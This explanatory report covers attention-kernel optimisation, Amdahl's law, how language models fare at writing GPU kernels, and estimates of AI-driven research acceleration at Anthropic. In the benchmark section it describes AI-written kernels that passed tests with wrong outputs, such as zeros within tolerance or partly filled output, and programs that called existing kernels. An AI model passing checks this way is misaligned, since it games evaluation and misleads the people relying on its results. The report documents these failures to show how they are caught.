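For each token, attention compares a query with the keys of other tokens to produce scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. A text of 32,768 tokens produces about 1.07 billion scores for each attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism in a layer). At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 gigabytes. The fast memory is far too small to hold them. For example, *MpFA* (2026) describes an attention kernel that has 256 kilobytes of one such memory for each group of cooperating threads.

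Kernels therefore used to write all the scores to main memory and read them back, as *Sim-FA* (2026) explains. Softmax made this hard to avoid. The weight of a score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the whole row, so a kernel seems to need every score before it can calculate any weight.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the problem by working through the text in tiles and keeping a running softmax. *AVO* (2026) describes the method, which for each query goes as follows:

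1. Load a tile of keys and values into fast memory and calculate the scores s for that tile.
2. Update m, the largest score so far. Subtracting m from every score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the chip's number format.
3. If m has risen, multiply the running sum and the running output by e^(old m − new m), which puts them on the new scale.
4. Add e^(s − m) to the running sum for each score, and e^(s − m) times the token's value to the running output.
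5. Discard the scores and load the next tile. After the last tile, divide the output by the sum.

Suppose the first tile has scores of 1 and 2 with values of 10 and 20, and the second has a score of 4 with a value of 30. After the first tile, the maximum score so far, m, is 2, the sum is e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368, and the output is 10 × e^(−1) + 20 = 23.68. The second tile raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies the sum and the output by e^(−2), then adds 1 to the sum and 30 to the output. The sum is now 1.185 and the output is 33.20. Dividing the output by the sum gives 28.0, the same answer as ordinary softmax on all three scores.

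FlashAttention never stores the full table of scores in memory. In the backward pass, it recalculates the scores instead of reading them back, which requires more arithmetic but takes less time. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a two- to threefold speed-up over standard attention in PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks. Nvidia quotes a 7.6-fold speed-up and a 20-fold saving in memory. The gain depends on the chip and the length of the text.

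Each later version adapted the method further to the hardware. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among the chip's processors. FlashAttention-3, for Nvidia's Hopper chips such as the H100, fetches data and calculates softmax while the matrix units are working. Modular, an AI software company, reports that version 3 is up to twice as fast as version 2 and reaches 740 trillion operations a second on an H100, or 75% of the chip's peak. So version 2 must sometimes have left more than half of the H100's speed unused.

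*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) is a version for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. Blackwell's matrix units are about twice as fast as Hopper's, but the units that calculate exponentials for softmax have improved much less, so softmax had become a bottleneck. The new version calculates some exponentials with ordinary arithmetic and skips the rescaling in step 3 when it can. *FlashAttention-4* reports up to 1,605 trillion operations a second on a B200, which is 71% of the peak and up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library.

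Improvements have since become smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on a B200. Developers train language models with causal attention, in which no token attends to later ones. For causal attention, the new kernel was 8.0% faster in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass. If the backward pass takes two and a half times as long as the forward pass, attention takes about 5% less time overall.

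### Amdahl's law

How much a faster kernel saves depends on how much of the running time it used to take. If a kernel takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, so even an infinitely fast kernel can save no more than p.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23% means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, so it must originally have taken 1 ÷ 18.7, or about 5.3%, of training time. If 23% instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its original share was 4.3%.

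The same announcement reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel. If attention takes 10% of a run, this would shorten the run by at most 0.10 × (1 − 1/1.325), or about 2.5%. The 5% saving estimated for the new Blackwell kernel would shorten such a run by 0.5%.

A common mistake is to multiply the kernel's share of the running time by its percentage speed-up. For a kernel that takes 40% of the time and becomes 1.235 times as fast, this gives a saving of 9.4%, but the correct saving is 7.6%.

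Each further improvement to the same kernel also saves less, because the kernel's share of the run shrinks. If engineers made the Gemini kernel 1.23 times as fast five times in a row, they would save 1.0% of the run with the first speedup, 0.8% with the second, and about 3.5% with all five.

*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes kernels and improves them over many rounds. For two of these kernels, the paper reports both the kernel's speed-up and the effect on the whole system. One kernel, for a bookkeeping step in SGLang, a program that runs language models for users, was 4.78 times as fast as the code it replaced. In 24 tests on Nvidia's H200, the time to serve requests fell by less than 1% in 21, fell by slightly more than 1% in two, and rose in one. The other kernel, which assigns tokens to experts in DeepSeek's models, was only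 1.36 times as fast as before but raised the number of tokens processed per second by 1.9–3.0%. Amdahl's law implies that the first step originally took roughly 1% of the running time and the second 7–11%, which explains why the smaller speed-up improved overall performance more.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to estimate how much a language model could save across an entire workload. When a 70-billion-parameter model answered prompts on A100s, 85.9% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned, and 8.9% went to simpler operations that seemed open to improvement. When a 14-billion-parameter model was being trained, the simpler operations took 16.1% of the time.

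OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote faster kernels for 22 of 56 test problems, with a median speed-up of 1.235×. If it did as well on the simpler operations, the saving would be (22/56) × (1 − 1/1.235) × 8.9% ≈ 0.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 1.2% for the training run. The paper's table gives 1.3% and 2.4%, but those figures match the measured success rate for recommendation systems. Its abstract gives roughly 1%.

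This estimate assumes that nobody can improve the kernels experts have already tuned, which may be too pessimistic. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called CUDA-L2 that beat one of Nvidia's matrix libraries by 11% on 16-bit multiplications. The best-tuned kernels are the hardest to improve, but four matrix kernels took 82.8% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model. Making all four 11% faster would cut the total time by 8.2%, far more than improving all the simpler operations is likely to save.

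### AlphaEvolve's search and Google's production figures

AlphaEvolve needs a working program and an evaluator, which is code that tests and scores any modified version. An engineer marks the parts of the program that the system may change. The search then repeats a cycle:

1. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
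3. The evaluator compiles and runs each new program, checks that it is correct and measures its performance.
4. The program and its score go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to use in later prompts.

Automated search suits kernels because a computer can quickly check both correctness and speed. For the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. Google DeepMind says such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

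Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (July 2026) add in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve reduced redundant writing in Google's Spanner database by 20% and the storage used by software by nearly 9%. They do not update the figure for Gemini's training time, so the best public evidence about a leading model's training is still the 1% saving reported in 2025.

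A 1% saving on a $500 million training run is worth $5 million, which is probably many times what the search cost. The saving matters much less to a forecast of capabilities, because if training efficiency improves threefold a year, it improves by 1% about every three days.

### What language models achieve on kernels

KernelBench, the standard test of kernel writing, has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and complete networks. In each task, a model must replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel that produces the same output. According to Wiedemann and colleagues, even leading models at first wrote correct kernels for only about 20% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 did so for 91.1% of the single operations that Agarwal and colleagues counted.

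Reported speed-ups depend heavily on the baseline. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs operations one at a time, without fusing them. PyTorch can also compile the code, which fuses many operations automatically. Kernels from chip makers and specialist engineers are usually harder to beat than either.

| Source | Test and hardware | Baseline | Speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | KernelBench, Nvidia GPUs | PyTorch eager mode | 3.70x on average |
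| Wiedemann and colleagues | KernelBench, with kernels in SYCL, a language for several makers' chips | PyTorch | 2.3x on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | KernelBench single operations, A100 | Fastest of eager and compiled PyTorch | 1.24x median, for the 22 of 56 kernels that were faster |
| *KLINEAGE* | Five expert kernels on each of two Nvidia chips | Kernels from vendors' libraries | 1.12x |
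| Yang and colleagues | 30 operations from Alibaba's servers, an unnamed non-Nvidia chip | Kernels in use | 0.99x median for the best agent |
| *K-Search* | Four attention and mixture-of-experts kernels, H100 and B200 | Expert kernels from the FlashInfer library | 0.56x on average |

Kernel-Smith's average speed-up of 3.70x comes mostly from the middle level of KernelBench, where fusion helps most and the average was 7.77x. On complete networks, the average was 1.02x. These averages count any kernel slower than PyTorch as zero, but a few very large speed-ups can still dominate them.

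*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model plan a series of changes to a kernel separately from writing the code, so that one bug did not make the system abandon a good plan. Its mixture-of-experts kernel was 14.3 times as fast as one from OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, but still less than half as fast as the expert-written kernel. K-Search rarely beat the expert-written kernels in FlashInfer, but its kernel for a public contest ran in 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the best human entry.

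In *KLINEAGE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did better against tuned code by giving an agent lessons from expert kernels. Their system simplifies an expert kernel one step at a time, checks that each version still works, and records when the reverse step would help. With these lessons, an agent produced kernels that ran at 1.12 times the speed of the vendors' kernels, compared with 0.25 and 0.54 times for two other agents. However, the lessons came from the same expert kernels that the agent then had to match, so the result does not cleanly test whether it can discover new optimisations.

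The study by Yang and colleagues gives the best picture of what a working service needs, because its 440 test cases come from Alibaba's records of more than 10,000 chips. It weights each operation by its share of total time. Five operations account for about 64% of the weight, and one attention operation accounts for 36%. The study measures performance against the shortest possible time in the formula above and gives a failed operation a score of zero.

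The best of six agents, which used GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the hardware limit. None beat the kernels already in use on the median operation, although Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1%. The agents did much worse on operations limited by arithmetic than on those limited by memory. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a median of 0.9% of the hardware limit on arithmetic-limited operations and 20.7% on memory-limited ones.

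These scores probably understate what the agents could do with familiar tools, because they had to use FlyDSL, a kernel language almost absent from their training data. When Yang and colleagues added reference kernels, optimisation notes and a better search procedure, a stronger model's score on selected operations rose from 28% to 42% of the limit, and its attention kernels beat the ones in use. The models tested are also no longer the latest.

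Some apparent successes rely on existing kernels instead of new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of the cases right, but its programs spent only 43.8% of their running time in FlyDSL code because they often called existing PyTorch or vendor kernels. Du and colleagues check for such calls while the program runs.

Other kernels pass the tests with wrong answers. KernelBench accepts numbers that are within a fixed distance of the correct ones, about 0.01 for 16-bit arithmetic. In one softmax task, each row has 393,216 numbers that add up to 1, so a typical number is 0.0000025 and a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. Agarwal and colleagues found that one kernel with a recorded speed-up of 283x had filled in only 0.3% of its output. Another kernel, which they took for their best result for two days, had applied softmax to small pieces of each row separately, so each row added up to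 384 instead of 1.

Simple checks catch both errors. An evaluator can measure the error relative to the size of the correct answer, confirm that each row adds up to 1, and reject any measured runtime shorter than the hardware allows.

Even a correct, fast kernel may not help in a working system. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good benchmark scores often slow down inside the software that serves models to users, because benchmarks use artificial inputs and simplified interfaces. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) says that a team also needs tests on realistic inputs and a quick way to withdraw a faulty kernel, which is extra work that a benchmark speed-up doesn't account for.

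### Why a 52-fold speed-up does not transfer

Anthropic tests its models by giving them training code to speed up. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. This is strong evidence that the models became better at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast.

The score is a ratio, so it depends on how slow the original code was. If a model achieves 52x only by running the same calculations faster on the same chip, the original used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of the chip's maximum speed. A production run at 40% utilisation could gain at most 2.5x in the same way. Its engineers have already made most of the changes that account for the 52x, such as fusing operations and using the matrix units.

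The same pattern appears elsewhere. Engineers at the payments company Klarna say they used AlphaEvolve to double the speed of one of its largest training pipelines, whereas Google had gained 1% on Gemini. Kernel-Smith made a newly released research module from DeepSeek 14.59 times as fast, partly by removing slow Python code. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that optimisation might speed up a hasty first version 20-fold, but a version that engineers have worked on for months perhaps threefold. These guesses fit the measured cases fairly well.

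A forecaster can estimate the end-to-end saving from a kernel speed-up like this by checking what share of the hardware limit the starting code reached. If that share is unknown, the speed-up is very little help in predicting the saving in a run that is already tuned.

### The ceilings on utilisation and precision

Reaching full utilisation would give a one-time 2.5-fold gain, or about 20% a year if spread over five years. In practice the achievable gain is smaller, because chips also have to exchange data and recover from faults. Even FlashAttention-4, a single kernel that specialists designed for one generation of chips, reaches only 71% utilisation. If a whole run reached 71%, the gain would be 1.8-fold, or 12% a year over five years.

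Actual runs also suggest modest gains. Improvements other than FLOP reductions contributed only 1.1x in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began with well-tuned code, and roughly 2.25x in Gundlach's breakdown of the falling cost of GPT-2.

Lower precision has a limit too, because a number needs at least one bit. Chips typically double their peak speed when the number format halves in size, so going from 8 bits to 1 would allow at most an 8-fold gain, and going from 4 bits to 1 a 4-fold gain. Models lose quality well before reaching 1 bit unless developers find ways to compensate. *MpFA* already uses 4 bits for the queries and keys in attention and 8 for the values, so part of the possible gain has already been taken. The one-bit minimum also limits methods such as Google's TurboQuant, which compress the data a model stores during inference.

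Starting from 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, full utilisation would give a 2.5x speedup and lower precision at most another 8x, for a total of 20x. That is less than three years of progress at threefold a year, and nobody expects to achieve all of it. Byrnes therefore seems right that such optimisations have a ceiling on fixed hardware.

### What the ceilings leave out

New chips give engineers more to optimise. Suppose an attention kernel takes 100 milliseconds, with the matrix units working at full speed for 70 and softmax and data movement taking the other 30. On a new chip with matrix units twice as fast and everything else unchanged, the kernel takes 35 + 30 = 65 milliseconds, and utilisation of the matrix units falls from 70% to 54%. If engineers redesign the kernel to reach 70% again, it takes 50 milliseconds.

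FlashAttention has roughly followed this pattern. Version 3 reached 75% utilisation on the H100, and version 4 reached 71% on the B200 while running more than twice as fast. Kernel work can therefore remain valuable indefinitely without raising utilisation, because without it developers would use a smaller and smaller share of each new chip's capacity. A forecast that assumes developers will use new chips as efficiently as old ones already includes this benefit.

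Amdahl's law also assumes that the workload stays the same, so it leaves out the benefits when a better kernel makes a different workload possible. At 131,072 tokens, one head's table of attention scores would take 34 gigabytes. FlashAttention doesn't store the table, so developers can train on much longer texts than would otherwise fit in memory. The saved memory can also hold a larger model or more text per step.

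Longer texts also increase attention's share of the run time. If attention takes 10% of the time and developers make each text eight times as long while keeping the total number of tokens the same, attention takes roughly eight times as long and the rest of the run takes as long as before. Attention's share rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or 47%. The 32.5% attention speed-up that saved 2.5% of the run time before would now save 11.5%.

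Inference may have more room for improvement than pre-training. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's parameters for each token. A 30-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 60 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 18 milliseconds to read it. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed, so utilisation is about 0.3%.

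The chip is already reading as quickly as it can, so a better kernel that does the same work can't save much, let alone make this 300 times as fast. Serving 100 users at once shares each reading among 100 tokens and raises utilisation to about a third. Smaller number formats and designs such as mixture-of-experts also reduce the amount of data the chip has to read. The hardware limit in the earlier formula is therefore a better measure of headroom than utilisation.

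Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference because the model generates many answers before each update. Its workloads are also newer and change more often than those of pre-training, so engineers have probably tuned them less. That could leave room for severalfold gains, but developers rarely publish hardware utilisation for these runs. A forecaster can reasonably allow for larger savings than in pre-training, with wide uncertainty.

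### Counting the same compute twice

Byrnes describes a form of double counting in which a laboratory buys more chips and treats its recovered utilisation as algorithmic progress. The error compounds with each expansion. Suppose a developer doubles its chips three times, and each time utilisation falls from 40% to 30% before engineers restore it. Training FLOP per day rises 8-fold. An outsider who also multiplies by 1.33 for each recovery gets a 19-fold rise in effective compute, which is 2.4 times too high.

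New number formats can cause the same error. In Byrnes's example, a chip can run lower-precision arithmetic quickly, and engineers then find a way to train at that precision without losing much quality. If this cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, the developer may attribute the saving to its software, while an analyst who tracks peak operations per dollar has already counted it under hardware.

To avoid both errors, a forecaster can first calculate the FLOP a run actually performs, using the training-time formula and the peak speed for the number format used. They can then multiply that total only by software gains that reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. This excludes the 1% from AlphaEvolve, which is already counted as higher utilisation.

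## Judging whether research returns are diminishing as AI does more of the research

Finding a way to halve the cost of a training run almost certainly takes more work now than it did ten years ago. But laboratories have also hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments and handed part of the research to AI systems. Efficiency will keep improving at the same pace only if these inputs grow fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty.

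### A slowing rate and a rising cost

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers makes training three times as efficient in one year. The next year it has 200 researchers, and efficiency triples again. A plot of efficiency against time shows a steady trend, although each researcher contributed half as much in the second year. If the laboratory then stops hiring, the trend will slow, and an outsider who doesn't know about the hiring freeze may conclude that the field has suddenly run out of ideas.

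In the usual model, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, the returns to research. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), which is about 1.4 if r is 2 and 4 if r is 0.5.

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last, whatever the value of r. Returns always diminish in that sense, so the useful question is how quickly. If effort grows by a constant percentage every year, efficiency does too, and progress looks steady as long as someone funds the growth in effort.

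### Why 1 is the threshold

When AI does the research, better software can increase the research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a loop in which AI systems find algorithms that make smarter AI systems, which find still better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion would compress several years of AI progress into one year through software alone.

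Take the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

1. Efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one.
3. With twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and an infinite number of doublings would take less than two years in total, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. If r is 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months.

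Progress can still speed up when r is below 1. A laboratory whose AI systems suddenly do ten times as much research will make faster progress for a while, but the speed-up fades unless the laboratory keeps adding chips or people.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort, both measured in doublings. The table combines four of the yearly efficiency factors discussed earlier with two assumed growth rates for effort.

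| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.7x | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and both inputs, software progress and research effort, are poorly known. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and r would change in proportion. Research effort is even harder to measure because it combines people, whose skill varies, with chips used for experiments, which laboratories rarely disclose.

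Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case for taking an explosion seriously in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They rely largely on an estimate from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input (r = 1.4). If language models are similar, fully automating the research would put the feedback loop above the threshold of r = 1. Their argument shows that an explosion is plausible but not that it is likely, because the estimate comes from one field and is too close to 1 given the uncertainty in the table.

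### The compute bottleneck

The calculation above also assumes that AI researchers are the only input. In practice they need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't create more chips. Tadepalli, whose pooled estimate of efficiency gains appeared earlier, uses a simple formula for the two inputs:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling the rate with labour alone requires 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5, times as much labour.

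The formula also raises the threshold for an explosion. If research compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases the effective research effort by only 1.46 times, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating, and an r of 1.4 would no longer be enough. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would move the threshold back towards 1. This helps less if researchers have to test ideas near full scale, as the scale-dependent gains described earlier suggest they sometimes do.

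Tadepalli's formula has no ceiling, because enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more pessimistic view is that the two inputs complement each other, so researchers can do little without free chips. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity formula. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.5 and the weights are the same as Tadepalli's, the rate with fixed research compute is 1 ÷ (0.55/labour + 0.45).

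| Labour, with research compute fixed | Rate of progress, Tadepalli's formula | Rate of progress, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 3.5x | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.0x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2x |

The two formulas give similar answers for small increases in labour, so they are hard to distinguish using past data. But their answers differ enormously for the large increases that matter in an intelligence explosion. Giving similar research teams very different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover could help show which formula fits better.

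### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure their own acceleration

Laboratories have better data than outsiders, but most figures they publish measure activity rather than the speed of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. *Because 8 ≈ e²*, a July 2026 note from METR, points out that the value of the extra code depends on how much code matters relative to researchers' other work. Some of the code may contribute nothing and have been produced only because researchers enjoy having an AI system write programs for them.

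Anthropic has also created an R&D Automation Index, which grades its AI research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

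The rise from under 1% to 26% may speed up research by much less than it suggests, because Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to kernels. If those tasks took up 26% of researchers' time, and AI reduced that time to zero, researchers would get 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much done. AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true effect could be larger, but we can't tell how much larger from the index alone.

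Employees' own estimates are higher still. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that its technical staff thought they were about four times as productive with the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) points out that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well without any AI if its employees did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Redwood, which researches ways to control AI systems, thought this very unlikely.

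In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. The study in which programmers thought AI was helping them while it slowed them down is another reason for caution.

A better measure is how quickly the resulting models improve, which Anthropic tracks with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Mythos Preview that the index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic credited the change to human research, having interviewed the people involved and traced the gains to specific advances they had made. It also thought that doubling the pace of progress would take much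 more than a fourfold gain in productivity.

Over the following months, Anthropic published higher estimates of AI's effect on its research speed. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card came out about six weeks before METR published its assessment, so it wasn't a reply to METR's higher figure.

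OpenAI relies more on milestones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A forecaster can't convert these milestones into a rate of progress without knowing how much the automated tasks matter.

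### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

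Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and tentatively puts the share at about 80%. At that share, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress from 1 to about 1.7, and other improvements would account for the rest of the rise to 1.9. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This fits Anthropic's earlier account, which credited human researchers with the first signs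 of faster progress.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of compute for training or experiments, or of algorithms left to find. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

These findings make it harder to argue that returns have collapsed, but they do not show that returns have stopped diminishing. If researchers had nearly run out of useful ideas, extra AI labour would have made little difference. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and progress only doubled, most of the extra labour would have gone into overcoming a shortage of compute or the growing difficulty of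 finding ideas.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone might finish some code in a twelfth of the time and then wait a week for chips to test it on.

### How robust is the doubling?

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others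 how to go faster.

The figure of 1.9 depends on choices that readers can partly examine. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

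Epoch AI's public index supports the lower figure for the industry as a whole. The best public scores rose by about 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), so the pace at the public frontier did not double.

One way to reconcile the two is that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025 and has since caught up. METR lists an unusually low earlier growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the fastest recent progress is in models the public hasn't seen. METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adding recent internal models raised the estimate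 from the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9. He argues that a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the usual rate, could still explain the data from public models alone.

Adding three models to the end of a series can change its slope substantially. If Anthropic's next few public models continue at the faster pace, the case for a lasting change will be much stronger.

AECI also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving fastest on those tasks because developers can train on them with automatic rewards. METR mentions this as another possible source of overestimation, but it also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and that AECI sometimes understated improvements in real-world effects.

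In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

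### What the assessment reveals about architecture and kernels

METR saw much of the information useful for forecasting architecture and kernel gains. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, its data included the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and improvements in chip utilisation, inference efficiency and data efficiency. Anthropic redacted the detailed description, and the published findings don't show how much each of these contributed to the acceleration.

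Kernel work is unlikely to explain much of it, because chip utilisation can't exceed 100%. If METR counts training compute in operations performed, its finding about training compute excludes any gain from higher utilisation. Better kernels could still have helped indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

Architecture is harder to rule in or out, because a new design with a scale-dependent gain could raise the slope of AECI for a year or more, but so could better training data or better reinforcement learning methods. The assessment is evidence that engineering gains of some kind have continued at Anthropic, and perhaps sped up greatly, but not that automated architecture search works.

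### How much labour a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Effective compute has two factors, training compute and software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the acceleration, so software progress must more than double.

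We can check her reasoning with figures from earlier sections. Suppose training compute normally grows 4.2-fold a year, software efficiency grows threefold a year, and benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

1. Effective compute normally grows 4.2 × 3, or 12.6-fold, a year.
2. At 1.9 times that pace, it grows 12.6^1.9, or about 123-fold.
3. Training compute still provides 4.2 of this, so software must provide 123 ÷ 4.2, or about 29.
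4. Because ln 29 ÷ ln 3 is about 3.1, software is progressing 3.1 times as fast as before.
5. If research compute is no higher than usual, Tadepalli's formula requires 3.1^(1/0.55), or nearly 8, times the labour.

| Acceleration | Source of the figure | Implied software gain per year | Labour required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest alternative analysis | 3.9x | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | All developers included | 8x | 3.3x |
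| 1.9x | METR's main estimate | 29x | 8x |
| 2.9x | Highest alternative analysis | 370x | 21x |

The software gain of 29x a year is well above nearly every estimate in the earlier section on training efficiency. Either Anthropic has made extraordinary progress, or AECI overstates how much Anthropic's models have improved in general. The second explanation is quite plausible because AECI focuses on checkable tasks. The 370x figure in the last row is hard to believe.

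Cotra puts the acceleration in software progress at 2 to 3 times, in round numbers. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times. She then adjusts this upward because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to sustain the higher pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months.

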